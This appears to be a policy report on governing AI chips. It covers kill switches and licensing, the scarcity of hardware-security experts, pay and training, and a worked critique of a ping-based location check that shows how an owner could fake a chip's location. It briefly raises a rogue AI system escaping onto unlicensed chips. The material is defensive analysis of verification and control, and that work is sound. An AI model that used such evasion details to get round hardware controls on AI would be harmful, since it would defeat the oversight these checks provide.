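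Built-in limits on chips avoid the worst objections to kill switches only while the limits stay fixed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law describes RAND's idea of a chip that can communicate only with a set group of other chips. If the factory fixes the group, nobody needs a key after the sale. But chips break, and someone with a key must then approve each replacement. If that approver is careless or hostile, the operator could be unable to repair the cluster.

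Expiring licences and shared keys weaken the theft objection to disabling chips, but the objections about outages, trust and permanent flaws remain. These remaining objections are strongest when one government has the power to disable other countries' chips. They would be weaker under a treaty whose members all owned governed chips and shared the signing keys, because each member would have something to lose if the power were abused.

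Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that people have also begun to discuss CNAS's licensing idea as a way to stop a dangerous AI system. Smuggling matters less here, and most owners would probably cooperate in an emergency. But a rogue system could move to any machine without the licensing mechanism, so CNAS suggests that countries coordinate to put it in all cutting-edge chips. A single fault, or a dispute among the key holders, could then disable all of those chips.

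## Why is security expertise scarce in AI governance, and how do teams get it?

Most prominent critics of controls on AI chips work for or with chipmakers, so a government that wants an independent opinion needs its own specialists. People who work on AI verification often say there are too few such specialists, but the evidence is mostly their own testimony.

### How good is the evidence?

In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya calls the field "still tiny and bottlenecked by talent and funding". The post describes a workshop in Berkeley, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, where about 40 people spent two days planning how to verify compliance with AI treaties. Cankaya wants to recruit data-centre network engineers, cryptographers, hardware security specialists and arms-control veterans, among others, and writes that a community working on AI treaty verification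 is "essentially nonexistent" in mainland China. Cankaya knows the field well, but was also appealing for colleagues and money.

The only head count is an old one in 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI hardware*, which estimated that in mid-2023 the equivalent of 10–20 full-time people worked on governing computing power and another 3–12 forecast AI progress from hardware trends. The author, who worked at IAPS, made the estimate by asking around and counting known names. It covered only people motivated by existential risk, so it would have missed a chip engineer who worked on the same problems for other reasons.

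Surveys of cybersecurity as a whole find widespread staff shortages. IT Brew's *Headcount grew in 2025 but skills shortages remains an issue* (2025) reports that 63% of 16,029 professionals surveyed by ISC2 said they were short of staff, down from 68% a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Organizations Have Unfilled Cybersecurity Positions* reports an ISACA survey in which 65% of firms had unfilled security posts. SANS, a security training company, reports more than 2,500 open advertisements for AI security engineers in March 2026. Governance teams therefore compete with many other employers, but these figures don't measure how many people can attack a chip, because most of those firms need people to monitor networks.

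Posts that stay empty for lack of applicants would be better evidence, but job listings don't reliably identify them. A listing may stay up after the vacancy has ended or close without attracting anyone suitable. One recruitment site still showed a RAND security post more than six months after it went up, while RAND's *AI Security Resident* (2026) closed after 38 days. At one point the AI Security Institute's careers page showed no open technical roles, so some of the shortage may be of funded jobs, which recruiting more experts would not fix.

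Nobody seems to have counted the professional backgrounds of people who write about hardware governance. Ansari's complaint that hardware engineers rarely write about it is plausible, but there are exceptions, including the report by O'Gara and colleagues. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) sorts AI security talent into eight categories, including hardware, so that government agencies can start listing the experts they have and finding the gaps. Until somebody does this, there is much better evidence that the field is small than for any particular estimate of how many people it lacks.

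### What the jobs ask for and pay

Pay is the only cause of the scarcity supported by specific figures. OpenAI asks for at least ten years' experience for its *Hardware Platform Security Architect* role and offers $293,000 to $490,000 plus equity. None of the governance employers discussed below offers as much as $293,000.

Many AI governance jobs do not require a security background. IAPS's *Researchers / Senior Researchers* (2025) lists experience with secure computing facilities as one of several acceptable backgrounds; another is journalism. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* (2026) states, "You don't need to be a career security specialist". Two posts in Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Vacancies* involve finding "attack-resistant" ways to check AI data centres, but ask for AI expertise and do not mention security. Even TamperSec, which builds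 protective enclosures for AI chips, lists secure hardware design as a bonus for its engineers.

RAND's job requirements are stricter. Its *Associate AI Security Resident* role requires engineering experience and the ability to build threat models, and its *AI Security Resident* role requires three to five years of relevant work. At the start-up Lucid Computing, the *Member of Technical Staff* role covers cryptography, hardware security and software for AI chips.

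| Employer and post | Security experience | Pay per year | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hardware security architect | 10+ years in hardware security or hardware–software design | $293,000–$490,000 plus equity | Remote in the US |
| RAND, AI security resident | 3–5 years of relevant work | $118,500–$261,400 | Washington |
| RAND, associate resident | Security or other engineering | $90,400–$176,500 | Five US cities |
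| IAPS, compute policy researcher | One of several accepted backgrounds | $60,000–$220,000 | Remote |
| AI Security Institute, security engineer | Learned on the job | £65,000–£145,000 | London or other UK offices |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, two postdoctoral posts | Not mentioned | £40,178–£59,396 | Oxford |
| TamperSec, two engineering posts | A bonus | £45,000–£70,000 or $120,000–$160,000, plus stock options | London or San Francisco |
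| Lucid Computing, technical staff | Cryptography or hardware security, among other skills | Not listed | San Francisco or London |

The salary ranges cover different levels of seniority, and American salaries are higher than British ones in most technical work. A fairer comparison is a senior specialist at the top of RAND's range, who would give up $32,000 to $229,000 a year in salary, plus equity, by turning down OpenAI. That person's work at OpenAI would still partly serve governance, because securing the company's hardware helps protect its model weights, but an OpenAI employee would have a conflict of interest in verifying the company's claims.

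Employers have found some ways to raise pay. At the AI Security Institute, the top salary of £145,000 includes a £70,395 technical allowance on top of the civil service base. The maximum pay for RAND's security residents is 43% higher than the maximum for its *AI Policy Resident* (2026). In 2025, though, RAND advertised the same $246,600 maximum for its security residents and for its *Research Lead AI Security Policy*, for which security engineering was preferred but not required.

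### Causes that are harder to measure

Security experts are scarce partly because training takes so long. 80,000 Hours says the most needed expertise comes only from years of studying or working with hardware. A chip start-up's advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff*, lists secure boot, key management and attestation among other skills, and includes the line "Very few candidates tick every box here".

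Secrecy also keeps some qualified people out of AI governance. People who test unreleased chips usually sign confidentiality agreements, so much of what they learn never reaches the governance literature. Some of the best training is inside government. RAND prefers applicants who have completed American government programmes for cyber operators, and RAND's *Steven F. Comer* describes a senior resident who spent 12 years supporting government cyber operations. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's engineer needs a security clearance, which normally requires five years' residence. Such rules make sense for a national agency, but a treaty needs specialists whom both sides accept, and a clearance from one side may make them less acceptable to the other.

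Laboratory costs vary too much to be the only cause of the shortage. The equipment for the TEE.fail attack was cheap, but a server full of AI chips is expensive, and a researcher who cuts chips open needs spares. Much of the work is therefore too expensive for an individual or a small think tank.

Security experts and AI governance researchers also have too little contact. In *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, Egan told a 2025 security conference that vendors and cloud providers were developing protections for AI workloads "with limited input from the broader security community". Governance researchers sometimes publish where few experts in attacking hardware will see the work. For example, Tee and Happel presented the hardware security method in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* at a leading machine-learning conference.

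Some specialists may stay away because they dislike the policy. Campaigners such as CAIS Action Fund have had to answer comparisons with the Clipper chip, so some distrust exists, but nobody has surveyed security researchers on how many would refuse this work. I expect them to object more to kill switches than to protecting weights, so a team that works on both may lose people who are willing to work on only one.

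### Hiring, borrowing and contracting

A team can hire one experienced person and let others learn from them. The AI Security Institute seems to have done this. It advertised for a *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer* while founding its security engineering team, and a later job post offers strong software engineers mentoring and a learning budget. Courses and fellowships can also help existing staff, but not in time for a bill that Congress will vote on this month.

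Paid reviewers are quicker and avoid much of the pay gap, since they can keep their industry jobs. Ten days a year at a hypothetical $2,000 a day would cost $20,000. The reviewer should see the threat model before the design is fixed, because after that they can usually correct only the wording. The team should also ask who else pays the reviewer, to check for conflicts of interest.

For questions that need equipment, a team can contract with an attack laboratory or an engineering firm. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes two such projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that records network traffic from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes the work. Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded red team (a group that attacks a system to test it) controls the test plan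 and publishes its findings, including negative ones. Those testers have better incentives than a certification laboratory paid by the manufacturer.

University researchers have developed many of the attacks that matter most to governance, including TEE.fail and Battering RAM, without needing a commission from anyone in governance. A governance team could partner with a university group simply by lending it a server and agreeing to let it publish its findings.

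Prizes can reach people whom no team would think to hire. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* (2025) considers funding dedicated attack teams, closed competitions that give vetted entrants time and resources, and open competitions. An open prize works well for software that anyone can download, but an unclaimed prize for breaking the enclosure around a $30,000 chip may only mean that nobody capable had a chip to break. Closed competitions cost more, but the organisers know who tried and for how long. Organisers also need a rule for duplicate reports, which caused the PlayStation 5 dispute.

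Governments could prepare before they need security experts. LawAI proposes bringing outside experts into government during an AI-related security crisis, which would go faster if officials had already vetted them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends funding pilot verification projects so that people gain the know-how before a treaty requires it.

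### Seven professors and a location check

Interviews are the cheapest way for teams to get security expertise, but a brief on location verification shows their limits. The unsigned brief, which builds on IAPS's 2024 report, drew on interviews with seven professors: Ari Juels, Yuval Shavitt, AbdelRahman Abdou, Katharina Kohls, Nicolas Christin, Yong Liu and Zachary Weinberg. They did not write it, and it warns against reading it as a statement of their views. Readers therefore cannot tell which professor supported which claim, or whether any of them would reject the conclusion.

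The experts were well chosen for the network part of the problem. Four of the seven wrote papers among the brief's ten references, and all four papers are about locating computers or files by timing. The design reflects that knowledge by avoiding landmarks on private backbone networks, which can add artificial delay, and by accounting for internet providers that route domestic traffic through another country. It also requires the computer's main processor to pass on messages signed by the AI chip without being able to create them.

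An expert can catch mistakes like these in an hour, because they follow from the design. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, a practitioner points out another. If a chip measures its own distance from Google's servers, its owner can set up fake Google servers in the same building, and the chip will wrongly calculate that it is close to the real ones. Making the servers prove their identity prevents this, and the brief includes that requirement.

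Nobody can determine the system's accuracy in an interview. The brief relies on results showing accuracy of about 100 km in Europe, with 80 landmarks, and in the United States, with 450. Export officials worry more about Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan, where the cables are different and the border may be closer. According to the brief, accuracy in permitted countries "requires empirical validation". A team could start by renting servers in those countries and timing replies between known addresses, which requires no access to AI chips.

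Teams also need to test whether an owner can copy the chip's key. The brief requires that the processor be unable to duplicate the AI chip's credentials, but a design could fail to meet that requirement. Tee and Happel avoid relying on the key by recognising each chip by its hardware fingerprint. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests, and a fingerprint cannot show where a chip is. Longview listed similar open questions about an existing prototype, including its resistance to key extraction and its accuracy when an owner manipulates the timing.

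Experts also have gaps in their knowledge that they aren't aware of. Before EUCLEAK, even a good specialist would probably have called Infineon's signature code sound. A team can learn about known attacks by interviewing experts, but finding new ones requires trying to break the device.

### What funders have paid for

Longview, which advises donors, expected to award $2 million to $10 million through its 2025 call for proposals. It wanted prototypes of location checks, licences and bandwidth limiters, as well as enclosures that fit existing Nvidia chips. It also wanted attacks on new and existing security features, and workshops for people from fields that "don't typically interact". It preferred work that teams would publish openly and could put into use within five years. It offered to pair applicants with collaborators, which would help a policy team that had an idea but no engineer.

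In its review of 2025, Longview Philanthropy says it directed over $50 million to more than 50 projects and helped start the field of hardware-enabled mechanisms. Hardware received only part of that money, which also funded work on nuclear risk, policy advocacy and other areas.

These are small sums for hardware. Longview considered seeding a dedicated organisation to build flexHEG, with $2 million to $10 million and a target of two to three years. At OpenAI's advertised salaries, $10 million would pay one specialist for 20 to 34 years, well short of the 50–90 person-years that Petrie and Aarne expect flexHEG to take, so the seed money would probably cover only a start. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple instead propose a publicly backed programme, modelled on the US defence research agency DARPA or on a dedicated research organisation. A public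 budget also seems the likelier way to fund work that takes longer than a grant lasts.

### Judging a candidate without a specialist

A team with no security staff cannot easily tell a confident answer from a correct one when interviewing candidates. The simplest remedy is to bring in a professor or consultant, who could set a task, read the answers and join the final interviews in two or three days of work.

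Known failures make good interview tasks because a layperson can check the answers. The team could describe the Clipper chip's design without naming it, or a location check in which the chip does the timing, and ask how an owner would get around it. A good candidate should notice that the Clipper chip's checksum is too short, or that the owner could set up a fake server for the location check. A better one will also ask who the opponent is and how much the attack would cost on the thousandth chip. AI models can find such flaws too, so the candidate should explain the answer in conversation. The interviewer should also change the problem halfway, for example by giving the owner spare chips to destroy.

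Published attacks that a manufacturer has confirmed are strong evidence of skill. Many capable people have none because their best work is classified or confidential, so teams must judge them by references and a sample of new work. RAND asks for a writing or code sample, and IAPS sets a written task. TamperSec uses a one- to two-hour exercise that simulates the job, followed by a paid trial. A trial on a real problem, reviewed by an outside specialist, is probably the best test a small team can afford. A security clearance shows that a government trusts someone with secrets, not that they can find flaws.

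The team should also ask the candidate which parts of the problem they would hand to someone else. Designing protocols, probing silicon and measuring internet delays are separate specialties, and a candidate who claims to have mastered all three is probably overstating their skill in at least one.

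## How can a governance researcher learn enough security?

A team that hires a good specialist still needs colleagues who can follow the specialist's answers and see what they mean for policy, though these colleagues don't need to be able to break a chip's security themselves.

| Level | What the person can do | Work that needs it | Rough time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Follow a security argument and ask the right questions | Briefing officials, commenting on a bill, commissioning a review | 50–100 hours |
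| Modeller | Write a threat model that a specialist accepts | Proposing a mechanism, drafting a standard, setting the terms of an outside test | About 600 hours |
| Breaker | Find an unknown flaw in a real device | Testing a location check or an enclosure against its owner | Several years |

The times are estimates pieced together from course lengths and job requirements, because nobody seems to have recorded how long governance researchers take.

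### Reading an argument

The usual starting point is Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, which is free online. It has more than 1,000 pages, but a reader interested in chips can begin with the chapters on opponents, protocols, metering, seals, tamper resistance and side channels (leaks of secrets through a device's timing, power use or emissions). At 20 pages an hour, 250 pages take about 12 hours.

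A reader also needs to know what each cryptographic tool guarantees, but not how to prove it. Dan Boneh's free online Stanford course covers this in several weeks of part-time study, and a reader can skip the harder proofs. For governance, *Recommendations for people getting into technical AI* collects reading lists that MIRI made for its own fellows, intended for the first "couple dozen or so hours" after an introductory course.

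One good exercise is to read a certified chip's public security target, list the attackers it leaves out, and then read about a published attack such as EUCLEAK. *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, a study by the security company CENSUS of attestation on Nvidia's H100, is also useful. It reports that the main functions worked as expected, but a policy briefing that stopped there would mislead, because CENSUS also found that outsiders cannot independently verify the firmware that everything else depends on.

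### Writing a threat model

Modellers need some experience of how sound designs fail. The Cryptopals challenges, a free set of programming exercises, provide it by having learners write code that breaks weak encryption. In one exercise, the learner recovers a signing key from signatures that reuse the same *k*, the mistake Sony made on the PlayStation 3. The first six sets contain 48 exercises, which would take 96 hours at two hours each.

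AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security* is more relevant to chips. It requires no security background, and its first week covers threat modelling, trusted platform modules, confidential computing on GPUs, side channels and supply chains. Most days start with a historical break-in, followed by hours of lab work on the control that might have prevented it.

Four weeks of such a course, the Cryptopals exercises and an eight-week supervised project take about 600 hours. The project matters most, because the researcher has to write threat models and have a specialist correct them. Once the corrections change only the wording and no longer overturn the conclusions, the researcher has nearly learned enough.

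### Breaking a device

Kits such as ChipWhisperer, an open-source board for measuring a chip's power use and disturbing its supply, let beginners extract a key from a practice chip at home. The simplest boards cost tens of dollars. *Power Analysis Attacks*, a textbook by Stefan Mangard and colleagues, explains the statistics. Learners can then rerun recent research from the IACR's *Transactions on Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems 2026* (2026), which marks papers whose code and data are available or work as described.

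Unlike AI chips, practice chips are slow, documented and easy to probe. RAND's security residency requires three to five years of relevant work, and even an expert like Roche worked on EUCLEAK on and off for two years. A governance researcher would usually do better to get good at threat modelling and pay a specialist to attack the hardware when a question requires it. A weekend with a practice kit is still worthwhile, because reading a key off a power trace makes it hard to keep treating "stored in hardware" as a guarantee.

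### Programmes in 2025 and 2026

| Programme | Length | Places | Who it suits | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Bootcamp, London, August 2025 | 4 weeks | Not stated | AI safety researchers new to security | None found |
| AI Security Bootcamp, Singapore, April 2026 | 7 days | 10–12 | Experienced security professionals | None found |
| Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security, undated | 2–6 weeks | Not stated | People without a security background | None found |
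| Heron fellowship, applications to December 2025 | 4 months, 8–30 hours a week | Not stated | Security or cryptography specialists | None found |
| MIRI technical governance fellowship, summer 2026 | 8 weeks | 5–20 planned | Early-career researchers | Reading lists only |
| Cambridge ERA fellowship, summer 2026 | 10 weeks for the next cohort | 8 in technical governance | Mixed backgrounds | Project titles |
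| MATS systems security track, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | Not stated | People with depth in systems or security | None yet; scheduled to end on 4 December |

Several of these programmes teach AI to security specialists rather than security to governance researchers. *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* invited AI safety researchers who were new to security, but the second run, *AI Security Bootcamp Singapore*, was aimed at security professionals and ended with a day on AI control and hardware governance. *Heron AI Security Fellowship* requires a strong security background but no AI experience. MATS's *Systems Security*, a track in a Berkeley research fellowship, wants "real depth in systems or security work". The organisers may have concluded that teaching AI to security specialists is quicker than the reverse, which would fit the estimates above.

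People coming from governance have fewer options. *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) describes a MIRI fellowship that offered $1,200 a week for work on questions such as whether today's AI chips are really too insecure for remote verification, but MIRI does not plan another soon. Of the eight technical governance fellows listed in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, one had done research in hardware security and another was a computer architect. Most of the others worked on model behaviour or law. ERA's next round runs from January to March 2027 (*Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027*).

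Shorter events mainly help people meet. Apart Research's *The Technical AI Governance Challenge*, a weekend hackathon in early 2026, offered $2,000 in prizes and interviews with Lucid Computing or MIRI. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that a one-day verification meeting in May, held alongside a leading academic security conference, drew over 100 researchers and engineers.

There is little evidence that any of this works. A separate university programme on AI security surveyed its 78 participants before and after and found that their knowledge had improved, with six workshops teaching about as much as twelve. It did not test whether anyone could write a threat model. Fellowships have produced some papers. Tee wrote the GPU fingerprinting paper with Happel during the Pivotal fellowship, testing 24 chips, and Bruna Avellar did part of the work for a report on export checks as a fellow at IAPS.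 These two examples show that fellows can contribute to such work, but nobody can estimate a success rate without knowing how many fellows produced nothing comparable.

### Reviewing a short proposal

Five questions take a reader a long way with a proposal for verifying chips: who holds the key, who controls the machine, what did anyone measure, what would one break cost, and what does a failed check trigger? A short proposal posted online in 2024 makes a good exercise. It tackles a real problem with ping-based location checks, which is that network congestion slows replies and so causes false alarms. Its remedy has four steps:

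1. A trusted server sends an ordinary ping to the chip's registered internet address and times the reply.
2. The server sends a challenge that the chip must sign, and times that reply too.
3. It subtracts the first time from the second, so that congestion, which affects both, cancels out.
4. It subtracts the signing time, measured beforehand in a laboratory. Whatever remains is the delay between the registered address and the chip's true location.

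The proposal assumes that signing takes under a millisecond, or at least a constant time.

The proposal does not specify which component holds the key. Nvidia's GPUs have a suitable key, but a design could use a different one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests giving each chip a new key, stored in a trusted platform module "or similar solution". If that module were a separate part, a smuggler could leave it behind, so a reviewer should make the proposer name the component. Even a key inside the GPU may not be safe. Tee and Happel warn that an owner might extract it with an ion beam or a laser microscope.

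The proposal's main flaw is that it subtracts the time of an ordinary ping, which is unsigned and can be delayed by the machine's owner. If the check used only a single timed reply, delaying that reply would only make the chip look farther away. With subtraction, the owner can delay the ping to make the chip look closer.

Suppose a chip registered in Singapore is actually in Shenzhen. The ordinary ping takes 2 ms, signing takes 1 ms and the detour adds 30 ms, so the signed reply takes 33 ms. The server calculates 33 − 2 − 1 = 30 ms and raises an alarm. But if the ordinary ping also takes 30 ms longer, the server calculates 33 − 32 − 1 = 0 ms, and the chip appears to be in Singapore.

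The proposal includes a check for this trick, which compares the ping with those of neighbouring addresses. That would probably expose a 30 ms jump, unless the owner also runs the neighbouring addresses. A simpler fix is to use the full 33 ms as the evidence. This shows only that the chip is within 3,300 km of the server, which correctly leaves Shenzhen possible.

As for measurement, the proposal gives ping times from one place in Canada to two cloud companies' data centres, and a published 10 ms median between two sites in South Korea. It contains no measurement of signing. Later work supplies some:

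- *ExclaveFL* (2024) fetched a signed report from an AMD processor in under 7 ms.
- *EnclaveX* (2026) timed a complete attestation of an Intel processor and an Nvidia H200 at 1.16 seconds on average. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the runs varied, was 31 ms over 100 runs, with no network delay.
- *TPM-Attest* (2026) measured 2.1 seconds for a signed report from a PC's trusted platform module, with a standard deviation of 110 ms.

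The last two figures include more than the signature itself, so they don't show that signing is slow, but a verifier still can't treat the duration of today's attestation procedure as negligible. At 100 km per millisecond, 31 ms corresponds to 3,100 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Averaging 100 replies would cut the random error to about 3 ms and take two minutes. But averaging doesn't help if the owner speeds up the computation, so the scheme needs a signing time that nobody can shorten. A new firmware command that signed only the server's random number might come close.

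The cheapest attack costs almost nothing, because the owner only has to change network equipment it already runs, and one change covers every chip behind that equipment. Extracting keys from GPUs would take laboratory work on each chip, so a threat model that considered only key extraction would make the scheme look far stronger than it is.

A failed check only raises an alarm. If the server tested 100,000 chips a week and one in a thousand failed by accident, somebody would have to handle 100 false alarms every week. Avellar and Grunewald suggest following up anomalies with video or on-site inspections, and demanding that an owner send a particular chip to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Owners could probably cope, since a study of 1,056 GPUs at one American computing centre found that the centre already replaced about 0.45% of them a year.

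Follow-up checks also need review. American prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, and that the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels to deceive inspectors. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a law firm.

The proposal, presented as a draft, identifies a real problem and lists several ways to cheat. It could give honest owners and their suppliers a cheap early warning that a chip has moved. But it is weaker against smugglers than the method it is meant to improve, and the usual way to handle congestion, keeping only the fastest of many replies, is simpler.

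Reports from established institutes deserve the same treatment. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of a network of landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* breaks such a figure down into 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. It also notes that a demonstration on H100 chips ran on Google's ordinary cloud servers, so the real cost might be lower. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as "high" while describing ways around it. They count a mechanism as useful if it makes evasion more expensive, so the rating is consistent with their analysis, but an official who saw only the rating could easily misread it.

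### AI models as reviewers

As of 2026, AI models can do part of a specialist's work. OpenAI's Codex helped a researcher find the flaws in the Nintendo Switch 2, and American agencies have said that AI companies disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. Tee and Happel used language models to generate ideas and experimental code, and checked all the results themselves. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could automate much of the review of export documents.

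Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI models and specialists at reviewing governance proposals. A current model should find the subtraction flaw above, which takes only arithmetic and knowing that the owner is the suspect. The prompt should mention that the owner is the suspect, because most writing about servers assumes that the owner is honest. With access to a rented server, an AI agent could also time the signatures.

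A model cannot solder an interposer, examine a seal or read a design that the manufacturer keeps secret. Even in the Switch 2 case, a person had to build the test rig. A clean review is also weak evidence of security, since Infineon's flaw went undetected through 80 certifications. Asking the same model five times helps less than it seems to, because its blind spots stay the same. Asking models from different companies is a somewhat better check.

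A team can measure how far to trust a model by giving it designs with planted flaws, and a few sound designs to count false alarms. The flaws should be new variations, because published ones, such as the Clipper chip's checksum, are probably in the model's training data. There is also a conflict of interest when a proposal would restrict the company that made the model. For an important decision, the team should run the model first and then pay a specialist to check its findings and look for what it missed. The specialist's time is better spent on the signing measurement than on the arithmetic.
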